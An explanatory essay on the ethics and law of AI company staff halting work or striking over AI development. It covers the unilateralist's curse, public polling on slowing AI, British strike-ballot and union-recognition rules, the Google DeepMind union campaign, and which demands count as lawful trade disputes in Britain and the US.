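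Bostrom and colleagues say that the problem is milder when someone can undo the mistake. Managers can restart a halted training run, but they can't recall a model once outsiders have copied it. So even the eight engineers have more excuse for a mistaken two-week halt than a company has for a mistaken release.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people first share what they know. If they still disagree, they can defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote among those able to act. Dissenters can keep their opinion while following the decision, or "comply in action, defy in thought". If a vote isn't possible, each person can estimate its likely result. The eight engineers could do this by consulting the other essential teams before they stop.

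One objection to this advice is that it would have silenced some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and his co-authors, stresses their concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember successful rebels better than the ones who did damage, and that Ellsberg's case might look different if the imagined vote included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published.

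### Do outsiders get a say?

Letting outsiders vote supports Ellsberg, but it also challenges the view that a staff ballot is enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour a step that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom oppose it. It seems wrong for the two to win. Many philosophers explain this with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

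A vote limited to those able to act may also be biased, because it leaves out people who are unable to act only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and stayed away. A vote among an AI company's staff has this problem. Coxon gave up any vote at Anthropic when he resigned, and people who refused on principle to work there never had one. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to a staff majority for stopping than to one for carrying on, since the staff chose to build the technology.

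A majority vote of AI staff would still represent only a few hundred or a few thousand specialists. AI affects nearly everyone, and nobody elected the people who make it, so by the all-affected principle they shouldn't decide alone whether its development speeds up or slows down. The same objection applies to the chief executives who called for a slowdown. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, responded to them in a statement that Common Dreams published as *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

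The objection is sharper in the United States, because the elected president opposed slowing down. In the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected the executives' proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A critic could say that staff who strike for a slowdown are trying to overrule the only elected person in the argument.

Supporters of a stoppage usually reply that nobody gave companies a mandate to build AI either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some evidence on this. Its pollsters asked 1,397 US adults in March whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Senator Bernie Sanders quotes the 5% in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* as a sign of distrust, but nearly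 half the sample had no opinion, which is different from feeling unrepresented.

If managers object that staff stopped work without the public's consent, it is enough for staff to reply that managers never asked the public either. The public could still reasonably say that neither side should decide for them.

Permission to do something is not a mandate to decide for everyone else. Companies may train models and employees may resign because no law forbids either, but that gives them authority only over their own actions. A president who declines to impose a slowdown hasn't ordered anybody to build AI, so researchers who withhold only their own work don't overrule him. Researchers who set out to halt the whole industry would be trying to make national policy, and a vote among their colleagues wouldn't give them the mandate that an election would.

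Nobody could follow the all-affected principle literally, because it would give people around the world, including those not yet born, a say in every training run as well as every strike. Under a more practical version, those who act should leave the final decision to institutions that answer to the public. A strike that delays a model until a regulator or legislature has had time to consider it fits that version fairly well, especially if the strikers promise to accept the result. A strike meant to last until the strikers themselves are satisfied does not, because they keep the final decision.

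### What Americans think about slowing down

Strikers who say the public is on their side can point to a good deal of polling. In a February 2026 survey, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

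People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, just after the executives' call, came closer to measuring whether people want a slowdown. Of 1,277 US adults surveyed online, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The remaining third or so were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about four to one, but they were only a modest majority of the sample.

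CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to halt AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China does. This seems to conflict with the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. The results probably differ because the polls asked different questions. Most people pick safety when they have to choose between safety and the lead, but many would like both. They might well support a slowdown that included China and oppose one that didn't.

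Support crosses party lines, though polls differ on how evenly. In a poll for The Economist taken from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October AP-NORC poll, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have changed some Republicans' minds between the two polls, but the questions were worded differently, so comparing the results can't establish that.

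The same AP-NORC poll weakens the argument that strikers would be defying the public by defying the president, since the Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But the public hasn't authorized anyone else to make decisions about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

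None of these questions was about a strike. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to researchers walking out over it. The respondents were also all Americans, while the models will affect people everywhere. Staff who stop work can cite the polls when critics accuse them of imposing a fringe view. But if they claim to act for the public, then like Booker T. Washington, they are making commitments for people who never chose them.

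## How do unions obtain a mandate to strike?

Before a British union can lawfully call a strike, it must hold a secret ballot of its members, and in most cases an outsider must check how the union ran it. The rules are fussy, but they produce a verifiable mandate, meaning that someone other than the organisers can check that it exists and how large it is. No letter or opinion poll about AI has yet produced such a mandate.

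Britain is also where staff at a leading AI company have come closest to having a union. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and at least a thousand people there may soon vote on whether two unions should negotiate for them. That vote wouldn't authorise a strike.

### A British strike ballot, step by step

People who strike usually break their employment contracts. A union that calls a strike induces that breach, and the employer could normally sue it. Parliament gives unions immunity from such claims during a trade dispute, provided they hold a proper ballot and give proper notice. Without immunity, the union risks a court order to call the strike off. Whether a dispute over what a company builds counts as a trade dispute is a separate question.

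Employers can go to court over a faulty strike ballot. So can the union's own members and members of the public who stand to lose goods or services, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Code of practice* (2026).

The department advises unions to finish any agreed disputes procedure before they ballot, and to consider help from Acas, the public body that conciliates between employers and unions. This is a weaker form of the last-resort test. Ignoring the advice isn't unlawful in itself, though a court can take it into account.

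The union must then ballot every member it reasonably expects to call out on strike, and no other members. If it plans to call out only researchers, members in other jobs cannot vote. Colleagues outside the union cannot vote either, even if the strike will stop their own work. People who join the union after the ballot may still take part in the strike.

At least seven days before voting opens, the union tells the employer how many members will vote, what kinds of job they do and where they work, but it doesn't have to name anyone. It also sends a sample voting paper at least three days before voting opens. This disclosure matters for a small group because managers learn how many members the union thinks it could call on.

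If more than 50 members can vote, the union must appoint an independent scrutineer, usually a specialist balloting body, a solicitor or an accountant. The scrutineer reports within four weeks of the ballot. Any voter or voter's employer can ask for a copy of the report for six months after the ballot.

The voting paper has a yes-or-no question on whether members are prepared to take part in a strike. If the union may want something milder, such as an overtime ban, it has to ask a separate question about "industrial action short of a strike". A research strike stops only some work and could count as either, so a union planning one would be wise to ask both questions. The paper also includes a fixed warning that strikers may be breaking their contracts, and it specifies who has authority to call the action.

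The wording makes a yes vote more informative than a signature on a letter. Members who vote yes are telling the union that they themselves would stop work, and presumably lose pay, not just giving an opinion about the dispute. The department discourages unions from adding a question about whether members "support" the action.

Until the summer of 2026 the union had to post a paper to each member's home and wait for it to come back. Since 25 August it has had other choices, which the Department for Business and Trade's *Code of Practice on Electronic and Workplace Balloting* (2026) describes:

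- In an electronic vote, the scrutineer sends each member a means of voting online, for example to a personal email address or phone.
- In a hybrid vote, the scrutineer posts a paper together with a way to vote online, and the member picks one.
- In a workplace vote, members show identification and put a paper in a ballot box at or near their work. The employer has to consent.

The union can choose one voting method or combine several, but the scrutineer runs the electronic system and must hold a recognised cybersecurity certificate. The department suggests that a union worried about interference from hackers or a foreign state consider asking the National Cyber Security Centre for advice. It would be reasonable for a union to do this for a strike ballot at a company that builds frontier AI models.

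For a strike ballot to pass, at least half of the members entitled to vote must do so, and more than half of the votes must be for action. The union then gives its members and the employer the full count, including how many people could have voted and how many voted no.

A successful ballot allows the union to call a strike but doesn't oblige it to. If the union goes ahead, it gives the employer ten days' notice, with the intended dates and the number of people it expects to call out. The mandate lasts 12 months from the close of voting. The union can end the action at any time without asking the members again, so its leaders have a good deal of discretion.

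On 24 November 2026, the National Union of Journalists completed one of the first large ballots under the new rules, in a dispute over compulsory redundancies at the BBC. *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia* (2026) reports that, outside Northern Ireland, turnout was 75.03% and 79.38% of voters supported a strike, so about 60% of all members entitled to vote supported it. The union set no strike date and said it would use the mandate only as a last resort.

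### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 has changed so far

Parliament passed the Employment Rights Act in December 2025, but different parts of it start on different days. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland set out the position on 12 November in Eversheds Sutherland's *The UK Employment Rights Act* (2026). These are the changes that matter most to someone organising a strike:

| Rule | Before the Act | December 2026 |
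|---|---|---|
| Turnout | At least 50% of members entitled to vote | Still 50%, with no date for its repeal |
| Extra test in important public services | Yes votes from 40% of those entitled | Gone for ballots opened since 18 February |
| Method of voting | Post | Post, electronic, hybrid or workplace, since 25 August |
| Notice of a strike | 14 days | 10 days |
| Life of the mandate | 6 months | 12 months |
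| Special protection from dismissal | First 12 weeks | No 12-week limit |
| Protection from lesser punishments | None specific to strikers | In force since 30 October |

The turnout rule still applies. Parliament has voted to repeal it, but the repeal takes effect only when a minister sets a date. Slaughter and May's *From roadmap to reality* explains that the government must first consider the effect of electronic and workplace voting. The government had meant to drop the rule once electronic voting was available, but according to Eversheds Sutherland it had still not confirmed a date in mid-November. A union that gets 49% turnout in December 2026 has no protected mandate, however many of the voters said yes.

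### A ballot at a site with 1,200 staff

Suppose a company employs 1,200 people at one site, and 400 of them belong to a union. The union ballots all 400 on whether to strike, and 210 vote, with 120 for and 90 against.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among members | 210 ÷ 400 | 52.5% |
| Yes votes among those who voted | 120 ÷ 210 | 57% |
| Yes votes among all members | 120 ÷ 400 | 30% |
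| Yes votes among all staff | 120 ÷ 1,200 | 10% |

The strike would be lawful, assuming the union did everything else correctly. The union will announce that 57% voted yes, and managers will reply that only one employee in ten did. Both figures are accurate. The managers' figure is the more misleading of the two if they present the other 90% as opponents, because 800 of those people had no vote. The union can speak only for its members, and it should give the turnout when it does.

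Even the other 280 members do not have to strike. The ballot gives the union authority to call on them to stop work, but British law forbids it from disciplining members who work during a strike, so the 90 who voted no can carry on working.

The ballot could have passed with much less support. With 400 members, the smallest lawful mandate is 200 votes cast and 101 in favour. Those 101 people would be about a quarter of the members and about 8% of the staff. In a school or hospital before February 2026, the union might also have needed 160 yes votes to meet the 40% rule, and the 120 yes votes would not have been enough.

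### The United States and Germany

American federal law requires no strike vote for ordinary private-sector strikes. The National Labor Relations Act protects the right to strike and lets each union decide how to use it. The United Auto Workers' constitution, for example, requires a two-thirds majority of those voting in a secret ballot, followed by approval from the national leadership. Workers without a union can walk out together without a formal vote. The security guards who authorised a strike at AI companies' Californian offices in 2026 were therefore following their union's practice rather than a federal requirement.

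Congress required strike votes during the Second World War but later abandoned the requirement. Workers usually voted yes, partly because a yes vote strengthened the union's position in negotiations whether or not anyone went on strike. British unions can use ballots in the same way, so a large yes vote may overstate how many people expect to stop work.

In Germany, the law on strikes comes mostly from court decisions, and no statute sets a ballot threshold, but the unions' own rules are often much stricter than Britain's. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, requires 75% of the members concerned to vote for a full strike. Under that rule, the union in the example would need 300 yes votes from its 400 members instead of 101. IG Metall can hold short warning strikes without a ballot. Once a full strike is under way, only 25% of the members need to approve a settlement to end it.

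IG Metall has good reason to require a high level of support before it calls a strike. A strike that only a quarter of members support may collapse within days, and an employer who knows support is that low may wait for it to end. When three-quarters have committed to striking in advance, the threat is credible and the union may not need to carry it out.

### Should the law set a threshold?

The first argument for a turnout rule is that a strike harms people who have no vote on it, and they can reasonably ask for some assurance that it wasn't called by a handful of enthusiasts. With no minimum turnout, a union of 400 members could hold a ballot in which 40 vote and 21 say yes, and it would have a lawful mandate from about 5% of its members. People who feel strongly are also more likely to vote, so a low-turnout result may not reflect what the other members think.

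In *Threshold for strike ballot votes should be repealed, says union leader*, Jones quotes the usual argument against turnout thresholds. Matt Wrack, who leads the teachers' union NASUWT, says that Britain elects its MPs and councillors without a turnout test, and that half the cabinet would be out of office if it applied one. The comparison is good rhetoric, but an election has to fill a seat however few people vote, whereas if a strike ballot fails, everyone stays at work and the union can try again.

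A better objection is that a turnout rule makes some no votes count in favour of a strike. In the example, 210 of 400 members voted, 90 of them against. If 11 of those opponents had stayed at home, turnout would have been 49.75% and the ballot would have failed, so the opponents' votes helped make the strike lawful. An opponent who understands the rule and expects a close turnout therefore has a reason to abstain, even though the rule is meant to be a democratic safeguard.

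A support threshold, such as the old 40% rule for public services, avoids this problem because a no vote and an abstention have the same effect. But it counts members who don't vote as opponents, even though some are on leave or have moved house, and others don't mind what the majority decides.

The supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, accept that a country may require a vote before a strike. They hold that only votes cast should count, and that any required turnout and majority should be reasonable. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association considers it excessive to require more than half of all the workers involved to vote for a strike, particularly in large workplaces.

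Wrack cites that view as a ruling against requiring half of eligible members to vote. It reads more naturally as an objection to requiring half of them to vote in favour, which would mean 201 yes votes in the example where British law asks for 101. The ILO's position counts more clearly against the old 40% rule, which measured support as a share of all eligible members, including those who hadn't voted. It is also aimed at restrictions imposed by states, whereas IG Metall chose its 75% rule for itself.

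The present British government's *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016 factsheet* says the Act, which introduced both thresholds, imposed "unnecessary restrictions and red tape", though that is more a conclusion than an argument. Electronic voting probably matters more to the outcome, and it weakens both sides' positions. Unions could fairly blame postal voting for some of the low turnout, but that excuse is now weaker. If most members can vote on their phones in a minute, though, turnout should rise and the turnout rule will seldom block a strike that has real support, so abolishing it would change less than either side suggests.

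Poorly supported strikes also tend to fail without legal intervention, because most people go to work. But this only limits strikes that need large numbers. It wouldn't stop the eight engineers who can halt training by themselves, and a percentage threshold might not either, since all eight might vote in favour.

The legal minimum is probably too low a target for AI staff. A strike over safety needs acceptance from colleagues, regulators and a public that didn't vote, and support from 30% of one union's members will persuade few of them. A union could set itself a higher standard and announce it before voting starts. The department's guidance already asks unions to tell members if they will consider turnout or the size of the majority in deciding whether to strike.

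### The DeepMind campaign

The union drive at DeepMind began in February 2025, after Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In the spring of 2026, staff who had joined the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Recognition means an employer agrees to negotiate with a union on behalf of a defined set of workers, known as the bargaining unit. Early in May, the CWU and another union, Unite, wrote to Google to request recognition and gave the company ten working days to reply.

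The letter came about a week after Google's classified deal with the Pentagon. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the staff's demands: an end to Israeli and US military use of Google's AI, restoration of the dropped pledge, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. It also reports that DeepMind staff around the world were considering research strikes.

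Headlines announced that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise, but Google disputed this. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson: "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize." Google was right about the procedure, because the 98% vote in favour came from existing union members, who tend to favour having a union, and nobody had asked the rest of the staff.

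The percentage is also hard to interpret because the Communication Workers Union's statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), gives neither the number of voters nor the number of members. It mentions "unprecedented numbers" of staff expressing concern by joining, which could mean 60 people or 600. The vote was good evidence that members wanted their union to approach Google, but outsiders couldn't use it to judge what DeepMind's staff as a whole wanted.

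On 19 May Google refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, before the unions could turn to the legal process. Google told staff by email that the talks might lead to a formal vote open to every eligible employee, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, which draws on a Guardian report. A vote of all eligible employees is a fair standard, and a company that has asked for one will find it harder to dismiss the result.

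Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, quotes the CWU's John Chadfield as saying that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The organisers emailed all UK staff the same day to urge them to vote when the ballot came.

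*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google had by then agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. Since 30 October, unions have had a legal right to seek access to workplaces to meet and recruit staff. Access doesn't make a union the staff's representative, and the legal right doesn't cover organising a strike.

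### How a union wins recognition

The committee first decides whether it can accept an application. The main requirement is that at least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit belong to the union. Until April 2026 the union also had to show that most of the workers were likely to support it, but the Employment Rights Act removed that test. If the committee accepts the DeepMind application, it will be confirming much less than majority support.

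The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) describes the next stage, in which the two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit and, if they can't, the committee decides. This stage can matter as much as the campaign because it determines who votes. Staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, who belong to the same CWU branch as the DeepMind organisers, reached this point in October after a disagreement over whether to include managers. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the committee set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November.

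The size of the bargaining unit at DeepMind is still a little uncertain. Bot Mutiny puts it at roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. If the unit excludes some kinds of researcher, a union that wins the vote still won't represent them.

Everyone in the unit can vote in the recognition ballot, including people who don't belong to the union. The union needs more yes votes than no votes. Until April it also needed yes votes from 40% of the whole unit, which would have meant 480 people out of 1,200. British law now sets a minimum turnout for strike ballots but not for recognition ballots. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half the office would vote. They don't legally need that, but they would struggle to claim to speak for 1,200 people if only 200 voted. Even if 601 people voted, the union could win with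 301 yes votes, about a quarter of the staff.

Voters probably won't be able to vote on their phones, because the August rules on electronic voting don't cover the committee's ballots. Eversheds Sutherland expects the government to wait until August 2027 to extend the rules to recognition votes.

Organisers can also lose a recognition vote, even with hundreds of committed supporters in the company. Staff at Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted on recognition in Britain in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports a turnout of 93.2%, with 24.7% of voters in favour. Rockstar had fired 31 union members the year before, and a tribunal has yet to rule on whether it did so because of their union activities. The dismissals may have frightened some voters, or the union may never have had much support beyond its own members.

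The process can also be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at a single Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee took more than a year to decide. Its *Recognition Decision* (2026), dated 1 June 2026, declared that the union was not entitled to recognition. DeepMind's organisers expect to vote within months, but they were still waiting as of 1 December.

If the unions win, they will face a further dispute over what Google has to discuss. Recognition ordered by the committee covers pay, hours and holidays, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers say staff can't bargain over which contracts the company takes. The campaign is mainly about military work, but LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays.

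A voluntary deal could go further. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that employers and unions may make collective agreements about the allocation of work, which might include an individual's right to refuse a project. The legal route can force Google to negotiate, but only about subjects that were never the organisers' main concern. They would have to persuade the company to discuss the rest.

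### A mandate to represent is not a mandate to strike

The DeepMind campaign has involved one vote so far and may involve two more. They differ in who takes part and in what the union may do afterwards:

| | Members' vote, spring 2026 | Recognition ballot, expected | Strike ballot, none announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | CWU members at DeepMind | Everyone in the bargaining unit | Union members whom the union expects to call out |
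| Question | Should the union seek recognition? | Should the unions negotiate for you? | Are you prepared to stop work? |
| Needed to pass | No legal rule | More yes votes than no votes | 50% turnout and a majority of votes |
| What a yes allows | A request to Google | Negotiation for the whole unit | A strike within 12 months |

A researcher could sensibly vote for union recognition and against any strike. Wanting a union to negotiate over working hours, or to raise an ethical objection with managers, commits a person to very little, while stopping work costs them money and may damage their career. Google couldn't tell from even a large vote for recognition how many people were ready to walk out.

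A British union doesn't need recognition to call a strike, so Rockstar's union could still ballot its members after losing so heavily, and the CWU could ballot its DeepMind members now if it had a lawful dispute. If the ballot succeeded, the CWU would have authority to call those members out on strike, but not to negotiate for their colleagues.

If negotiations fail, a union that has won a recognition vote still needs a separate mandate from its members to strike. Most British collective agreements are binding "in honour only", as Lewis Silkin puts it, so a union can't usually sue an employer for breaking one. Its last resort is industrial action. Suppose that DeepMind's staff win recognition and persuade Google to accept a right to refuse military projects, but managers ignore it a year later. The recognition vote would let the union complain on everyone's behalf, but to call a strike it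 would have to ask its members how many of them would stop work.

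## May staff strike over what their employer builds or sells?

If every union member at Google DeepMind voted to strike until Google ended its military contracts, the ballot would easily meet the turnout and majority requirements. A court could still stop the strike, because British law protects strikes only for certain purposes. In the United States, legal protection also depends on why and how workers stop work. In both countries, staff are much safer making demands about their own work than about the company's products or customers.

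### What counts as a trade dispute in Britain

A union's immunity depends on there being a trade dispute. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines this as a dispute between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to one or more of these subjects:

- terms and conditions of employment, or physical working conditions
- hiring, suspension and dismissal
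- how the employer divides work or duties among workers
- discipline
- union membership
- facilities for union officials
- procedures for negotiating or consulting about any of the above, including union recognition

Products, customers and harm to the public aren't on the list. A strike to make the government regulate AI doesn't qualify either, because the dispute has to be with the strikers' own employer. The dispute can be about events abroad only if its outcome is likely to affect the strikers in Britain in one of the listed ways. A Pentagon contract that Google signs in the United States could therefore lead to a trade dispute in London if London staff had to work on it.

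If a strike has the wrong purpose, individual strikers lose protection too. According to Acas, dismissing someone for taking part in industrial action became automatically unfair in February 2026. But that applies only to protected action. The government's guidance *Your employment rights during industrial action* says that people dismissed over unlawful action usually can't claim unfair dismissal.

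### The Cup Final and apartheid

The closest British precedent for a strike over military AI is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*. In 1977 the BBC planned to broadcast the football Cup Final via a satellite over the Indian Ocean, which would let people in South Africa watch it. The broadcasting staff's union opposed apartheid, and its members threatened not to transmit the signal. The Court of Appeal sided with the BBC because the staff objected to where the broadcast would go and hadn't asked for any change in their own terms of employment.

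Lord Denning, one of the judges, said the union could instead have asked for a clause in members' contracts excusing them from taking part in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused the clause, or had refused to negotiate, "that might be a trade dispute". He added that terms of employment include practices both sides follow without writing them into a contract.

The engineers would have refused to send the same signal on the same afternoon in either case. But the clause would have given the BBC another way to settle, by excusing the objectors and finding other people to transmit the match.

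Denning's suggestion is less secure now than it was in 1977, when a dispute only had to be "connected with" one of the listed subjects. XpertHR's *Industrial action* explains that Parliament narrowed the definition in 1982, requiring a dispute to relate "wholly or mainly" to one of them, and that the new wording soon counted against a telecoms union. Its members had refused to connect the network of Mercury, a new private competitor to British Telecom. The union said they feared redundancies, which would have been a lawful reason. The Court of Appeal read the union's letters and documents and decided that it probably couldn't show that this fear, rather than its political objections to government policy, was the main reason.

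Teachers had more success ten years later, when one of their unions voted to boycott the new national curriculum tests. Wandsworth council's lawyer argued that the union was using sanctions to challenge the policy of an elected government, according to The Independent's *Teacher union faces court challenge*. The judges accepted that members had educational objections to the curriculum. But *Teachers' boycott gets court backing* (Hughes and Macleod, 1993) reported that both the ballot paper and the union's campaigns since 1990 had focused on workload, so the boycott was lawful. Strikers may have political motives as long as the dispute is mainly about their jobs.

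A dispute can also be about a single instruction. In 2003 the House of Lords considered the case of teachers who had voted 26 to 0 for action and refused to teach a disruptive pupil after an appeal returned him to their school. The employers argued that a dispute over a general rule could qualify but one over a particular order could not. Thompsons Solicitors' *P v NASUWT* quotes Lord Hoffmann's answer that a dispute about "what the workers are obliged to do" is about terms of employment. This helps researchers who object only to one training run.

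Striking over what may happen later is riskier. Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, describes a 1998 case in which hospital staff planned strikes to get guarantees about how a future employer would treat them. The judge found no dispute about their current terms. AI staff would have similar trouble if they struck now over work that a different company might ask them to do.

### Which of the DeepMind demands would qualify?

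DeepMind's organisers have made four main demands. No court has ruled on any of them, so the answers below are predictions based on these cases. The last column covers what Google would have to discuss if the Central Arbitration Committee ordered it to recognise the unions.

| Demand | Could British staff lawfully strike over it? | Would Google have to bargain over it? |
|---|---|---|
| End Israeli and US military use of Google's AI | Probably not | No |
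| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | Probably not | No |
| Create an independent ethics body | Only if it mainly deals with staff's own work | No |
| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | Probably | Probably only over effects on pay or hours |

A demand that Google end military use of its technology is about the company's customers. Google could meet it without changing most employees' duties. A researcher who works on weather forecasting, for example, would still have the same job.

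The pledge gives staff a slightly stronger argument. They could say that they joined a company that had promised not to build weapons, that everyone understood this to limit what managers could ask of them, and that it had become one of Denning's unwritten terms. Google would answer that the pledge was a public statement of company policy, not a promise to employees.

If the ethics body reviewed contracts, it would be part of how Google runs its business, but if it heard complaints from staff about the projects managers assign to them, it would look much more like a procedure for consulting them about their duties.

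The right to refuse is very close to the clause Denning described. But the organisers have made their case harder by asking for it together with the other three demands, and by focusing their public statements mostly on the contracts. The union official John Chadfield told Computer Weekly that staff could demand that Google "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts". Google's lawyers would use that statement in court, just as Mercury's lawyers used the telecoms union's letters.

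The law partly rewards clever drafting, but the two demands also differ in substance. Suppose Google gave every objector a right to refuse but kept the Pentagon contract. The dispute was about the strikers' duties if they would then go back to work, and about the contract if they would stay out, whatever the wording on the ballot paper.

### Why compulsory bargaining covers even less

Winning recognition wouldn't solve this problem, because it only lets a union force an employer to discuss pay, hours and holidays. A union can lawfully strike over more subjects than these.

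The gap is deliberate. The original recognition bill of 1999 defined collective bargaining broadly, covering much the same subjects as the definition of a trade dispute. The government then cut it to pay, hours and holidays. Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) quotes the minister, who called this "a minimalist selection" that both sides would probably find restrictive, giving them a reason to agree on something wider. This reasoning holds only if the employer also finds the short list restrictive, and a company that wants to keep staff out of its contract decisions may prefer it.

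The three subjects, pay, hours and holidays, do cover more than they seem to. Jet2, a British airline, had to recognise its pilots' union but refused to negotiate about most of a proposed system for drawing up rosters, arguing that bargaining covered only core entitlements, such as how many days off a pilot gets. The Court of Appeal ruled that Jet2 had to negotiate about when it publishes rosters and about a joint committee to monitor them, because both affect pilots' hours. The judge said that some proposals would be too remote from pay, hours or holidays, and that this was a question of degree. He added that Jet2 only had to negotiate and was free to say no.

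By the same reasoning, DeepMind's unions could probably bargain over night shifts during a training run, or over whether someone who turns down a project keeps their bonus. They would find it much harder to present the choice of projects itself as a matter of pay. The two sides can still agree to bargain over other subjects, before or after the committee makes its order.

American employers have a wider duty to bargain, covering wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", but it doesn't extend to the choice of customers either. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its staff there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain about the effects on those workers but not about its decision to drop the customer. A US union could therefore make Google bargain about what happens to staff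 on a military project, but probably not about whether to take on the project.

### Concerted activity in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which means workers acting together over their working conditions, with or without a union.

The classic case is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). On a very cold January morning in 1959, the furnace broke down in a Baltimore machine shop, and seven workers who had no union walked out. The company fired them for leaving without permission, and the Supreme Court ruled that the firings were illegal. The law protected the workers even though they hadn't made a formal demand before leaving and the company said it was already repairing the furnace. They also didn't have to show that walking out was sensible. American law therefore protects some walkouts that would fail a philosopher's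 last-resort test.

*Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) extended the idea beyond disputes with one's own employer. A Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter at the plant that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and urged readers to oppose an anti-union change to the state constitution. The Supreme Court held that the law protected the newsletter, even though the company controlled neither matter, because workers can improve their lot through politics as well as through bargaining. The Court added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees for the law to protect, and it left open whether workers could strike over the causes they may write about.

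A letter about military AI falls somewhere near that limit. In 2019 Google fired several engineers who had organised against its possible work for the US border agency. The National Labor Relations Board's lawyers left three of those dismissals out of their 2020 complaint against the company. In 2021, under a new acting general counsel, they concluded that Google had arguably broken the law in those three cases too. Google later settled, so nobody ruled on whether staff have a protected interest in what their work is for.

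In 2008, after mass protests over immigration law, the board's general counsel issued guidance that employees may campaign in their own time on a political issue with a specific link to their jobs. Under that guidance, if they leave work to campaign, the employer can enforce its ordinary attendance rules against them.

More recently, the board has been willing to find such a link. In 2024 it ruled for a Home Depot worker in Minnesota who had written "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on his work apron, because he and his colleagues had already complained about racism at their shop. In 2025 a federal appeals court set that ruling aside, finding that the company was justified in banning the message because of conditions at the shop, which was a few miles from where police had killed George Floyd. The case suggests that AI staff should connect a public cause to something that has happened in their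 own workplace. Answers are unlikely to be quick or settled, because the president appoints the board's members, its views change with them, and for most of 2025 it had too few members to decide any cases.

### Senior staff may have no protection

The American statute excludes supervisors from its protection, meaning people who use their own judgement to do things like hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. The courts have also excluded managers who set company policy. An employer can generally fire people in either group for joining a strike.

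A researcher who leads a team of five may well count as a supervisor, but one who directs a thousand AI agents and no people probably doesn't, since agents aren't employees. Researchers could also lose their right to strike if they won a real say over which models their company trains, because the company could argue that they had become managers. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and whom it admitted.

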